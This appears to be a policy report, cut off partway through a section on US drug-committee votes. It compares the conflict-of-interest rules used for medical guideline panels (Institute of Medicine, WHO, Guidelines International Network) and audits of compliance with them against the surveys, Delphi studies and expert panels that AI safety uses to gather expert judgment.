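# Applying conflict-of-interest rules from clinical guidelines to AI safety expert panels and surveys

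## Guideline panels, expert elicitation and conflicts of interest

A conflict-of-interest policy is a written set of rules on which outside ties an expert must declare and whether an expert with such ties may join a panel, chair it or vote. Medical organisations apply these policies to the groups that write clinical practice guidelines, which advise doctors and patients on which treatments to use. AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, also relies on expert judgment, because many of the harms it studies have not happened yet and there is little data on them. Its experts answer surveys, make forecasts and sign joint reports. The questions they address are often about the products of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of these experts work for those companies or take funding from them.

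Medicine wrote its rules for one kind of group doing one kind of work, so that work is the place to start.

### The work of a guideline panel

Besides affecting prescriptions, clinical guidelines can influence what health insurers cover and how others rate a doctor's performance, according to *Conflicts of Interest and Development of Clinical Practice Guidelines*. This is a chapter of a 2009 report by the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academies. It lays out a sequence of steps for developing guidelines, and many government bodies and professional societies follow some version of it.

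A sponsor, often a society of medical specialists, picks a topic, finds the money and appoints a panel. Most panels have 10 to 20 members from three to five disciplines, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011). The panel decides which clinical questions to answer and which outcomes matter. Then the panel or a contractor carries out a systematic review, searching the research literature and appraising it by methods chosen in advance. In 2008, a review of a complex topic could cost $300,000 to $350,000 or more. The panel drafts recommendations only after the review, tying each one to the evidence. Reviewers comment, the panel revises, and the sponsor publishes.

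The questions follow a template called PICO, which stands for population, intervention, comparison and outcome (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2025). "Do weight-loss drugs work?" is too vague for a panel to answer. "Among adults with obesity, does semaglutide lead to fewer heart attacks over five years than diet advice alone?" specifies all four parts, so two reviewers who search the literature for it should find roughly the same studies.

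Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to turn evidence into recommendations. Under GRADE, panels rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Certainty has four levels, from high to very low, and *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) explains how reviewers choose between them. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for flaws such as a risk of bias, imprecise estimates, inconsistent results, or studies that only indirectly match the question. They can also raise it, for instance when an effect is very large or grows with the dose (GRADE Working Group, *What is GRADE?*).

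The output is a table that anyone can inspect. Lima and colleagues reproduce one from a World Health Organization (WHO) guideline on COVID-19, for the anti-inflammatory drug baricitinib. About 130 of every 1,000 patients with severe or critical illness died on standard care, compared with 110 on the drug. The estimate pools four trials with 10,815 patients, and the certainty of the evidence on deaths is high.

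A recommendation has a direction, for or against, and a strength, strong or conditional. A strong recommendation implies that nearly every well-informed patient would make the same choice, while a conditional one implies that most would but a minority with different values would not. WHO names four main factors that set the strength: the certainty of the evidence, people's values, the balance of benefits and harms, and the resources a treatment requires. These factors can conflict. In its December 2025 guideline on GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, for obesity, WHO found the drugs' efficacy evident but made the recommendation conditional, citing limited long-term data, high cost, unprepared health systems and concerns about fairness.

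So panels still exercise a good deal of judgment after the evidence review. Two panels could read the same table and disagree about how strong a recommendation should be. GRADE is not a conflict-of-interest policy, and a panel of drug-company consultants could follow its rating method exactly. It does make some abuses easier to spot, because a strong recommendation based on low-certainty evidence is normally a warning sign. Lima and colleagues allow exceptions, including for life-threatening conditions and potential catastrophic harm. Much of AI safety would fall under the exception for catastrophic harm.

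Panels finish by discussing the recommendations and voting on them. For the obesity guideline, WHO gave the decisions to a group of researchers, clinicians, ethicists and people living with obesity. The American College of Rheumatology's lupus panels met online for two or three days, according to *A Qualitative Analysis of Patient Perspectives and Preferences in Lupus Management*. The chair presented the evidence on each recommendation and asked the patient members to speak first, and everyone voted after the discussion. Some panels set a threshold for agreement, and the panel behind *An Australian and New Zealand clinical practice guideline for the physiotherapy management* of spinal cord injuries required 75% within three rounds of voting.

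### Conflicts of interest and their types

Definitions of a conflict of interest vary, and none is generally accepted, as Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues noted in *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (2026). The Institute of Medicine defined it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment or actions where a primary interest is at stake. This definition comes from another chapter of the 2009 report, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, and the Institute reused it in its 2011 guideline standards.

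The primary interest is the purpose the expert is there to serve. On a guideline panel, that is chiefly the welfare of patients; in a survey about AI risk, it is giving an honest estimate to whoever will rely on it. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition, and favours to family, students or colleagues. Most are respectable, and secondary interests become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

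The important words in the definition are "circumstances" and "risk". A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict from the day they join a panel on that company's drug, and still has it if they vote against the drug. Saying so describes the doctor's situation without accusing them of bias or bad faith. The Institute's committee knew that people take offence anyway and that some institutions prefer softer phrases such as "relationships with industry", but it thought those phrases hid the risk.

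People who are told they have a conflict of interest tend either to point to their character and record or to ask to be judged on their decisions rather than their finances. The committee answered the first defense by saying that outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. The problem with the second is that many people affected by a decision cannot judge it, and those who can may find out only after the damage is done. This problem is especially serious for AI. A doctor's advice on a drug can eventually be checked against new trial results, but an estimate of the chance of catastrophe over the next five years is hard to check until the five years are up.

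Financial conflicts arise from benefits to the expert or close family, such as pay, shares, consulting fees, royalties and research grants. The Institute of Medicine counts grants from governments and foundations as well as company money, which matters in AI safety because philanthropists fund much of the field's non-profit research. In a notorious medical case, a volunteer named Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial. James Wilson, who led the research at the University of Pennsylvania, part-owned a company with a stake in the trial's success, and participants were not told this during the consent process. In AI, an engineer with equity in a frontier developer has a financial conflict when answering a survey question about whether governments should delay the release of new models.

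According to the National Academies chapter, conflict-of-interest policies concentrate on money because financial interests are easier to measure, which makes rules about them easier to apply fairly. The reason is not that money corrupts more than ambition does.

An intellectual conflict comes from the expert's own research or public positions, which may attach them to one answer. A radiologist who has published many papers in favour of mammography has one when a panel takes up routine breast screening. In AI safety, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) provides an example. It asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical AI safety and security work by importance and by how much progress $10 million would buy. Inviting first authors from each area's key publications was a sensible way to find knowledgeable people, but it also meant asking them whether their own line of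 work deserved funding. The survey was anonymous, so the organisers could not check whether respondents had favoured their own fields.

Institutional conflicts arise from the ties of an expert's employer or organisation. Haarmann and colleagues recount the case of Nancy Olivieri, who tried to warn of serious safety risks in a drug trial she was leading. By their account, the University of Toronto removed her from her position while the drug's maker, Apotex, was supporting the university's new medical centre. A researcher on a fixed salary who owned no shares could still have felt that pressure. A similar conflict could arise in AI for a scientist at a non-profit laboratory that depends on grants for one research method. If the scientist rates that method in a survey meant to guide funders, a high rating helps the laboratory whether or not the scientist gains personally.

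These types overlap in practice. The scientist in the last example probably also has publications on the method and a job that depends on the next grant. Haarmann and colleagues reviewed 48 publications on institutional conflicts and often could not separate these from individual conflicts.

### How AI safety collects expert judgment

Expert elicitation is the structured collection of expert judgments. The convener is the body that sets it up, chooses the experts and publishes the result.

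The simplest form is the one-off survey, in which many people answer a questionnaire once. Conveners use it to see how opinion varies across a field or, as O'Brien and colleagues did, to tell funders where money might help. Repeating a survey after some years gives a rough trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date AI researchers gave for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. But if different people answer each time, part of such a shift may come from the change in respondents.

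A forecasting panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does this so its organisers can track how each member's beliefs change as new evidence arrives. They aim to collect probabilities for specific events, so that someone can later score the forecasts.

The Delphi method adds feedback. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may revise their own in further rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three. They rated 24 kinds of AI risk, and between rounds they saw histograms of the ratings and the anonymous written arguments behind them. Conveners choose Delphi when they want priorities or agreement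 and do not want the most senior person to decide the matter. The method does not always produce agreement, and in this study experts remained far apart on how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

To produce a consensus statement, a group negotiates a text that its members can accept, usually without collecting individual ratings. The group publishes the text to show governments, funders or the public where experts agree. One example is the 2025 *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it describes the research landscape without ranking research directions. This may be part of why experts can agree on such a text.

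A standing scientific panel reports at intervals, mainly to give governments a common account of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2025 and again in 2026, does this for AI. Of these forms, the standing panel is closest to a guideline panel because its members work from published research.

### Where elicitation departs from a guideline panel

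A guideline panel judges a body of reviewed evidence, whereas in a survey, a forecast or a Delphi study, the experts' opinions are the data. For example, the estimate that baricitinib prevents 20 deaths per 1,000 patients (interval 8 to 30) comes from counting deaths in trials. Saeri and colleagues report a 21.5% chance (interval 16.9% to 26.4%) that dangerous AI capabilities cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carry on as they are, but this figure comes from averaging what experts believe. They state that their numbers "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Recruiting more experts would narrow the interval but would not correct a bias that the experts share.

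A guideline panel member with a stake in the answer may misread the evidence, but a critic can check their reading against the evidence table. In a survey, the experts' answers are the evidence, so a respondent's stake distorts the evidence itself, and a critic has no underlying table to check the answers against.

Medicine often lacks evidence too, so its contrast with AI safety is less sharp than it sounds. The Institute of Medicine held that expert opinion is not high-quality evidence, yet according to figures cited in *The Semmelweis Framework*, 66% of guideline organisations use it, mostly where studies are lacking. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* examined 66 guidelines and found 32 that allowed expert opinion. In those 32, 448 of 1,465 recommendations rested on opinion or on a grade of evidence that included it. Medicine also uses Delphi studies,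 such as one reported in *Optimizing GLP-1 therapies for obesity and diabetes management*, in which 15 clinicians and nutritionists rated statements about diet and exercise for patients on GLP-1 drugs. AI safety most resembles the areas of medicine where evidence is thin.

The other difference is that a guideline panel meets and votes, while survey respondents are often anonymous and never meet. Panel members who hear a colleague's interests can discount that colleague's arguments, and the chair can ask someone to leave the room. Voting also gives small groups power, since four members of a 15-person panel with a 75% threshold can block a recommendation. In a survey that reports the average of 150 answers, four people who each shade an estimate by 20 percentage points move the result by only about half a point. An interest shared by many respondents is a greater risk to a survey than the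 conflicts of a few.

Delphi studies fall awkwardly between panels and surveys. Hiding participants' names keeps junior experts from deferring to famous ones, which is much of the method's appeal. But it also means that an expert who reads a persuasive argument for trusting developers' own safeguards cannot tell whether a developer's employee wrote it.

However, an anonymous survey can still link each expert's answers across rounds. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, participants found their earlier answers already filled in at the next round, so the survey software must have kept such a link. A convener with this link could attach a declaration of interests to each set of answers without showing the other experts any names.

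## The rules in medicine: Institute of Medicine, WHO and GRADE-based panels

Medical conflict-of-interest rules begin with a declaration of interests, a written statement of relevant interests that an expert gives the convener before work starts. The Institute of Medicine, WHO and the Guidelines International Network (an association of guideline-writing organisations) all ask for one. They differ over who reads it and what happens to an expert who declares an interest.

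### The Institute of Medicine's standard

Before 2011, readers often could not find out who had written a guideline, let alone who paid them. The Institute of Medicine cites an assessment of 431 guidelines from specialist societies, 67% of which gave no information about the professionals on the panel. Its committee wrote standards for guideline developers, the second of which covers conflicts of interest. The parts of standard 2, numbered 2.1 to 2.4, are roughly in the order a convener would need them.

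Suppose a society of cardiologists is setting up a panel on a new cholesterol drug and wants to invite a well-known specialist. She runs a trial funded by a grant from the manufacturer, sits on its advisory board, owns shares in the company and has written an editorial recommending the drug.

Under standard 2.1, she declares all of this in writing before the society chooses its panel. The declaration covers commercial, non-commercial, intellectual and institutional activities, along with any work for patient or public groups. It includes planned activities as well as current ones, such as a consultancy due to start next spring. Income from treating patients can count too, since a surgeon who earns most of their income from one operation has a stake in whether a panel recommends it. Early disclosure helps the society because it is much easier not to invite someone than to remove a colleague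 who has already accepted.

Standard 2.2 extends disclosure from the convener to the whole group. Before work begins, the members discuss their conflicts with one another, and each explains how their own could influence the process or a particular recommendation. The cardiologist might tell the others that a strong recommendation for the drug would help her win her next grant. They would not learn this from a list of company names, and knowing it gives them something specific to listen for when she speaks.

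Under standard 2.3, members sell any investments that they or their family hold in organisations whose interests the recommendations could affect, and they leave those organisations' advisory boards and marketing work. The cardiologist can sell her shares and resign from the board, but she still has the grant and the editorial.

Standard 2.4 covers people in the cardiologist's position. Whenever possible, nobody on the panel should have a conflict. The committee accepted that some panels cannot work without conflicted members, such as specialists who earn much of their income from the treatments under review. On those panels, conflicted members should make up only a minority, and none of them should be chair or co-chair. On a panel of 15, the cardiologist could be one of up to seven conflicted members but could not lead the group. The committee would rather have kept her off the panel and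 used her as a consultant or reviewer of drafts.

Under the last line of standard 2.4, funders should have no role in developing the guideline, though companies may still provide the money. Some experts had wanted professional societies to refuse all industry funding for guidelines, and the committee noted their request but did not make it a standard. To illustrate their concern, the committee described guideline work on severe sepsis that was funded mainly by Eli Lilly and bore on the company's drug rhAPC. Many panel members had ties to Lilly. Lilly and the panel maintained that good randomised trials supported the recommendations. Critics thought the panel had undervalued other studies of standard treatments and passed over the drug's side effects. The committee did not settle the dispute, but it found the low trust in the guideline understandable.

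Several organisations already had rules like these. The American College of Cardiology Foundation and the American Heart Association let up to half of a committee's members have industry ties but kept those members out of the relevant votes. They also wanted the chair to have no conflict. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention, excluded anyone who earned more than $10,000 a year from medical expert testimony or similar work. Its chair and vice-chair decided how to handle smaller conflicts.

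Standard 2 is slightly stricter than the cardiologists' rule about numbers, but it has no equivalent of their rule about votes. It does not require recusal, which means withdrawing from the discussion, the vote or both on a question that touches one's conflict. The committee discussed recusal as a practice of other organisations. A panel could therefore meet every part of the standard while seven of its 15 members voted on products made by companies that fund their research.

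### WHO: from the form to the published summary

WHO (2014) adapted the Institute's standards in the second edition of its handbook for staff who produce guidelines, adding a step-by-step procedure and specifying who does what. WHO's staff manual contains further rules.

Anyone whom WHO invites to work on a guideline in a personal capacity submits a declaration-of-interests form and a curriculum vitae. This applies to panel members, evidence reviewers, the technical writer, individual peer reviewers and the methodologist, who is an expert in reviewing evidence and running panels. Observers who represent an organisation do not fill in the form, but everyone at the meeting must know whom they represent. According to the WHO staff manual, no outsider may contribute until WHO has received and assessed the form.

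The responsible technical officer, who is the staff member in charge of the guideline, and the director of that officer's department assess panel members' declarations. They can ask WHO's ethics office for help, and they do not take the expert's character into account. They first check that the form is complete and compare it with the curriculum vitae, which may show interests the expert forgot to declare. Then they decide whether any declared interest conflicts with the purpose of the guideline. Many do not. For example, shares in a maker of hip implants have no bearing on a guideline about malaria. If there is a conflict, they judge how much of a risk it poses. WHO considers this by far the hardest step and provides criteria for judging severity.

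Under the WHO staff manual, a prospective panel member who declares no relevant interests may start work, while the department and the ethics office review a declared conflict. The procedure therefore misses an interest that an expert leaves out, unless the technical officer notices it on the curriculum vitae.

When a conflict needs managing, the assessors choose how far to restrict the expert:

- They can do nothing beyond announcing the conflict at the meeting and publishing it.
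- They can let the expert join the discussion but not help formulate the recommendation.
- They can send the expert out of the room for both.
- They can keep the expert off the guideline entirely.

WHO warns its staff that disclosure alone does not adequately manage a conflict. The mildest option closely resembles disclosure alone, except that someone has considered the case and decided that disclosure is enough. The staff manual is stricter than the handbook about conflicts that affect only part of a guideline. Under the manual, the expert must stay away whenever the panel takes up that part and does not see the papers for it, so the expert cannot join the discussion even without a role in the decision.

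Some interests rule a person out of the panel. They are a shareholding above a set threshold in a company whose product is under consideration, a patent on a product that the guideline may recommend, and a spouse, partner or child who works for the manufacturer. For a longer list of interests, WHO tells staff to consider limiting the expert's part:

- recent employment or consulting for an interested company
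- financial ties to several such companies
- research funding from them, whether it went to the expert or to the expert's institution
- authorship of key studies behind a recommendation
- a major research programme on the treatment in question

Together, the two lists produce an odd result. A doctor cannot join the panel if her husband works for the manufacturer, but she may face only restrictions if she worked there herself until last year. A separate rule excludes nearly all current employees of interested companies.

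WHO has stricter rules for chairs than for ordinary members, because a chair generally has more influence over decisions. A chair, co-chair or vice-chair must have no financial conflicts and should avoid other conflicts if possible. If the panel's leaders are subject experts with their own views, WHO wants those views to differ. It also suggests appointing a methodologist as chair, since a methodologist is unlikely to have a stake in the answer. Most ordinary members should have no financial or non-financial conflicts, and people with financial conflicts should generally not be members.

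The strictest rule applies outside the panel, to the methodologist and the systematic review team, who should have no conflicts of any kind. A biased evidence table would mislead every panel member, including those with nothing to declare. The rules are loosest for peer reviewers, whom WHO may even choose for their conflicts. A panel writing about sugar, for example, might ask the soft-drink industry to comment on its draft, then consider the source when weighing the comments.

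At the start of each panel meeting, staff present a summary of everyone's declarations and the plan for managing each conflict, and members can update what they declared. The published guideline includes the same information, and WHO's Guidelines Review Committee, which must approve every guideline before publication, will not approve one without it. The declaration forms remain confidential. WHO (2017) sets a looser rule for WHO publications in general, which lets the Director-General decide whether publishing an expert's interests would serve the organisation.

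The handbook contains model entries for the published summary. Dr N.C., who owns shares in the maker of an antiviral drug, takes no part in any discussion of antivirals. Dr A.F., whose wife works at Merck, leaves the room while the panel discusses a Merck drug. Dr M.R. has consulted for Roche and several start-ups, but the guideline covers none of their products, so WHO takes no action. The handbook's list of exclusions, read literally, would have kept N.C. and A.F. off the panel, because N.C.'s shares are above the threshold and A.F.'s wife works for the manufacturer of a drug under discussion. A convener who copied the procedure would have to choose whether to follow the list or the examples.

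WHO does not accept money from companies for its guidelines. The ban also covers business associations and organisations that are not at arm's length from a company, so a manufacturer cannot pay through its trade body. Governments and foundations may fund guidelines, and the Gates Foundation funded WHO's guideline handbook.

### From the 2012 handbook to the current one

The first edition of the handbook, WHO (2012), was stricter about individuals. It barred consultants and paid speakers for interested companies, as well as anyone with a major academic programme on a product that the panel was likely to consider. The 2014 edition instead has staff consider these people case by case. The 2012 edition also barred anyone with a conflict from chairing a panel, while the 2014 edition bars only those with financial conflicts. This change to the rule for chairs is probably the most important one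 for a field in which most senior people have published a view on the main questions.

The 2012 edition excluded experts with a significant interest in a single company. Experts with links to many companies could join the discussion but not the decision. WHO may have assumed that the biases created by payments from rival companies cancel out. By 2014 it had changed its mind, noting that no evidence showed experts paid by several companies to be less biased than experts paid by one. Money from many companies might even indicate a general sympathy with industry. The 2012 edition also described the evidence jury, in which conflicted experts present evidence and unconflicted members decide without them. The 2014 chapter on conflicts doesn't mention this method.

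The second edition is still in force. In mid-2026 the WHO page for the handbook listed five extra chapters, on subjects such as qualitative evidence and diagnostic tests, but none on conflicts of interest. Recent panels still use the handbook. For example, WHO's guidelines on obesity in children and adolescents followed it, and a WHO steering committee managed conflicts, according to *Synopsis of the World Health Organization Guidelines on Childhood and Adolescent Obesity*.

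### Panels that use GRADE

Because GRADE has no conflict rule of its own, organisations that use it have had to write their own rules or borrow them. A common source is the Guidelines International Network. It had 100 member organisations, and members in 48 countries, when it published nine principles in October 2015, according to the American College of Physicians' *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest* (2015). The Network distinguishes direct financial conflicts from indirect ones, such as a stake in one's own research or professional standing. In paraphrase, the principles are:

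1. Developers make every possible effort to keep people with direct financial or relevant indirect conflicts off the panel.
2. One definition of a conflict, and one set of rules, applies to all members whatever group they represent, and the developer settles both before forming the panel.
3. Members declare their interests on a standard form.
4. The panel publishes its members' interests where users of the guideline can easily find them.
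5. Members update their declarations at each meeting and at regular intervals.
6. The chair has no direct financial or relevant indirect conflict. If this is unavoidable, a co-chair without conflicts leads the panel.
7. Experts with relevant conflicts and special knowledge may discuss individual topics, as long as the panel hears a balance of opinion.
8. Nobody with a direct financial conflict helps decide the direction or strength of a recommendation.
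9. An oversight committee develops the rules and applies them.

The Institute of Medicine would let a minority of members with financial conflicts vote, but principle 8 of the Network would let none of them vote. Principle 8 is more lenient about indirect conflicts, since a member who published the main trial of a drug can still vote on that drug. Principle 9 also adds an oversight committee, so that a chair does not have to rule on the conflicts of friends and colleagues. The nine principles do not cover the interests of whoever pays for the guideline.

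Saudi Arabia's National Guidelines Center rates evidence with GRADE and has a separate conflict-of-interest policy based on the nine principles, according to *A New Era of National Guideline Development in Saudi Arabia*.

The principles leave many decisions to the organisation that adopts them. Canada's task force on preventive care applies them strictly, according to *Recommendation on screening for chlamydia and gonorrhea in primary care*. Members declare their interests every year, when the task force selects new topics, and again at each of its three annual in-person meetings. Clinical experts attend working group meetings and check documents for accuracy, but they have no vote and no say in the direction or strength of a recommendation. The oversight committee that judges conflicts consists of the chair, the vice-chair and an official of the Public Health Agency of Canada, which funds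 the task force.

The European panel behind *Diagnosis and Management of Infectious Encephalitis in Adults* was less strict. Members knew about a colleague's relevant conflicts when that colleague spoke, and the panel saw no need to stop anyone from voting. It collected disclosure forms in 2020 and updated ones in March 2025, a long gap by the standard of principle 5. But members did not extract data from their own studies or rate the quality of those studies. The two sponsoring societies approved the guideline in November 2025, so panels were still using the 2015 principles a decade later.

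Some panels combine several sets of rules. *Clinical practice guideline on the use of single-operator cholangioscopy*, which covers a way of looking inside the bile ducts, followed the recommendations of both the Institute of Medicine and the Network. It used WHO's declaration form, sent out through GRADEpro, a software tool for GRADE panels. All 14 panel members were gastroenterology specialists, and 12 had long experience of performing cholangioscopy and a related procedure. Only one member reported a conflict, which arose from a business relationship. Under the Institute of Medicine's wording, a large income from performing the procedure would have been a conflict too, so a panel that draws on three sources of rules still has to decide how broadly to interpret them.

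Cochrane's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) requires, for systematic reviews, that the first author, the last author and at least two-thirds of the whole team have no relevant financial conflict.

| | Institute of Medicine, 2011 | WHO, 2014 handbook and staff manual | Guidelines International Network, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | In writing before selection, then discussed within the group | Form and curriculum vitae before the invitation is final; WHO staff assess them and publish a summary | Standard form, updated at each meeting and made public |
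| Chair | No conflict | No financial conflict; other conflicts avoided if possible | No direct financial or relevant indirect conflict, or else an unconflicted co-chair leads |
| Majority | Conflicted members no more than a minority | Majority free of all conflicts; some interests bar membership | Every effort to avoid conflicted members |
| Recusal | No rule in the standard | Case by case, from the decision alone up to the whole guideline | No part in deciding recommendations for anyone with a direct financial conflict |
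| Funding | Funders have no role | No commercial money, direct or indirect | No rule |

### How far organisations follow the rules

Neither the Institute of Medicine nor the Network can make a medical society follow its rules. In *Conflict of interest policies for organizations*, Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2012) studied 37 organisations with at least five guidelines each in a large US database between January 2009 and November 2010. They found publicly available conflict policies for guidelines at only 17 of them, and compared these policies with seven requirements from standard 2. No policy met all seven, and nine met none. These organisations had published their guidelines before the standards came out, so the figures are best read as a baseline.

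Brems, Davis and Clayton (2021), in *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines*, repeated the exercise for guidelines from 2018 and 2019. By then 36 of 46 organisations had a public policy, and all but two of those policies met at least one of the seven requirements. But 31 of the 36 met four or fewer, and only one met all seven.

| Requirement from standard 2 | Policies that met it (of 36) |
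|---|---|
| Written declaration before selection | 33 |
| Conflicts reported and discussed within the group | 28 |
| Conflicted members no more than a minority | 16 |
| Chair and co-chairs without conflicts | 15 |
| No conflicted members whenever possible | 11 |
| Divestment | 6 |
| Members explain how their conflict could matter | 2 |

Organisations had mostly adopted the rules that require paperwork. Seventeen of the 36 policies had no strategy for managing a conflict after a member declared it. The rarest requirement was for members to explain how their conflicts might bias them. This would take a panel only a few minutes, so the effort involved cannot be the reason for leaving it out. Perhaps few chairs want to ask an eminent colleague for such an explanation.

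A newer audit had similar findings, though its search ended in September 2021 and so covers much the same period. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* (Xun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) analysed the conflict policies in 54 guideline manuals. All 54 covered declaring interests, but only 34 covered assessing the declarations and 35 managing the conflicts. Just 19 defined a conflict of interest. Only 28 gave guidance on funding, of which eight specified which kinds to refuse and five recommended restricting the funder's role.

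Many organisations also broke their own rules. Brems and colleagues checked the disclosures in five guidelines from each organisation. Of the 16 organisations that limited conflicted members to a minority, 12 had broken the limit at least once. Of the 15 that wanted chairs without conflicts, ten had published at least one guideline with a conflicted chair or co-chair. Nine of the ten professional societies with a chair rule had broken it, compared with one of the four government bodies with such a rule.

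These counts could be too high, because Brems and colleagues included every commercial tie that a panel member disclosed, even those the organisation may have considered irrelevant to the topic. They could also be too low, because they leave out intellectual conflicts and because other studies have found that guideline authors often fail to disclose payments. In an earlier audit, *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, 41 organisations reported a rule that most committee members must be free of conflicts, and 25 of them had produced a guideline that broke it.

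The same audit found much better compliance with bans on direct industry funding, which only three of 47 organisations had broken. A funding ban is easier to keep because the organisation decides once, at the start, whereas a limit on conflicted members means turning away particular people whose expertise it wants.

WHO has more control over its own departments, because its review committee can refuse to approve a guideline. *Declarations and conflicts of interest in WHO guidelines* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examined 176 guidelines that the committee had approved. Of these, 157 (89%) reported declarations from outside contributors. Seventy-five of the 157 stated that nobody had a conflict, 57 reported at least one, and 25 did not state whether anyone had one. Declarations appeared in 92% of the guidelines that WHO developed alone and 79% of those it developed with partners.

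Of the 57 guidelines with conflicts, 45 explained how WHO had managed them. The most common measure, used in 34 guidelines, was to exclude the expert from deliberating on or formulating the recommendations. Fourteen guidelines had conflicts that WHO disclosed but did not otherwise manage. Twelve of the 57 gave no explanation, although some may be older than the rule requiring one. None of the 176 guidelines reported commercial funding, but 48 did not identify their funders.

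Wang and colleagues concluded that WHO probably reports interests better than other guideline developers. One of them, Susan Norris, worked for WHO and prepared its 2014 handbook, a tie of the kind that WHO asks its own experts to declare. Her tie probably had little effect on the counts, because two other researchers extracted the data independently from published documents. It could have had more effect on the favourable comparison with other organisations, which involves more judgment.

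An audit that relies on declarations will miss any interests the experts left out. In *Brief report of a pilot test of an audit tool*, Edmondson, Patrick and colleagues (2025) looked for undeclared interests at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the UK's health service. They searched publication databases, company registers and records of drug-company payments for each of the 48 panel members behind NICE's guideline on managing COVID-19. The members had declared 126 interests, and the search found another 280.

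Most of the 280 missing interests were harmless. NICE staff judged 75 of them likely to be relevant, and only ten would have led to further questions. Seven would have excluded the member from decisions, and all seven concerned academic work, such as research on the treatment of COVID-19, rather than payments from companies. The audit covered a single panel working at emergency speed, and everyone on the audit team had worked for NICE or advised it. More than half of the 280 could be found in PubMed, a free public index of medical research papers. The full search took too long for routine use, so the team produced a shorter version, which still worked when they used it to repeat part of the audit.

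## Whether conflicts change expert judgments, and whether disclosure helps

The rules on declarations, chairs and votes rest on the assumption that experts with conflicts tend to judge differently from those without. That is plausible, but researchers have found the difference hard to measure. Most of the evidence comes from comparing guidelines whose authors did and did not have industry ties, and from comparing votes by members of government drug committees.

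### Guideline recommendations

*Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) found 12 studies of how conflicts affect guidelines, all about financial ties. In one survey of people who had written guidelines in the 1990s, 87% had some dealings with the drug industry, and 59% had relationships with companies whose drugs their own guideline considered. But none of the 12 studies measured whether ties changed recommendations. The closest evidence was a handful of cases in which a recommendation suited an author's disclosed interests, and such cases don't show what the panel would otherwise have recommended.

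In the same survey, only 7% of authors thought their industry ties had influenced their own conclusions, while 19% thought such ties had influenced their colleagues. Both figures could be right, since several authors may have had the same colleague in mind, and the low response rate makes the exact percentages unreliable. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that a question like "Did your employer affect your answers?" at the end of an AI survey would reveal much about employers' influence.

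In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020), Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues combined studies of four kinds of document that recommend for or against drugs and medical devices. They measured relative risk, which here means how often documents with financial conflicts favoured the product, divided by how often documents without them did. A value of 1 means no difference.

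| Documents compared | Studies | Number of documents | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 4 | 86 | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) |
| Advisory committee reports | 4 | 629 | 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45) |
| Opinion pieces | 4 | 284 | 2.62 (0.91 to 7.55) |
| Narrative reviews | 4 | 457 | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.49) |
| All four kinds together | 13 | 1,456 | 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44) |

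The best estimate is that guidelines with conflicted authors favoured the product about a quarter more often than those without, or roughly one extra favourable recommendation for every nine guidelines. But the interval runs from slightly less often to two-thirds more often, so the guideline studies alone cannot rule out no effect. Only the combined figure clearly rules out no difference, and the team decided to calculate it after seeing the separate results.

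The estimates do all point in the same direction, and they resemble what other reviews have found for earlier stages of research. Industry-funded studies, mostly trials, reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies, and systematic reviews with financial conflicts did so 1.98 times as often as those without. If those figures reflect real bias, a panel with no conflicts could still be biased by the research it reads.

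Nejstgaard and colleagues found no sign that a conflicted majority did more harm than a conflicted minority, though they had too little data for a good test. No study let them compare conflicted chairs with conflicted ordinary members. The rules that medicine most often applies to panels, limiting the number of conflicted members and requiring a chair without conflicts, therefore rest on reasoning about how groups work, with little direct evidence to support them.

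The one study found on intellectual conflicts covered 12 breast screening guidelines. Panels that included a radiologist recommended routine screening about twice as often as panels without one (relative risk 2.10, confidence interval 0.92 to 4.77). This is a doubtful example of an intellectual conflict, because radiologists also earn money from screening.

### Votes on drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs may go on sale, asks committees of outside experts for advice. These committees are better than guidelines for studying conflicts because members hear the same evidence about a drug on the same day and then vote, and the transcripts are public.

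Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed transcripts of 221 FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, yet the FDA excluded committee members in only about 1% of cases. Seventy-six meetings produced a usable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. The researchers compared conflicted members with unconflicted members at the same meeting for those votes where members disagreed and some had conflicts.

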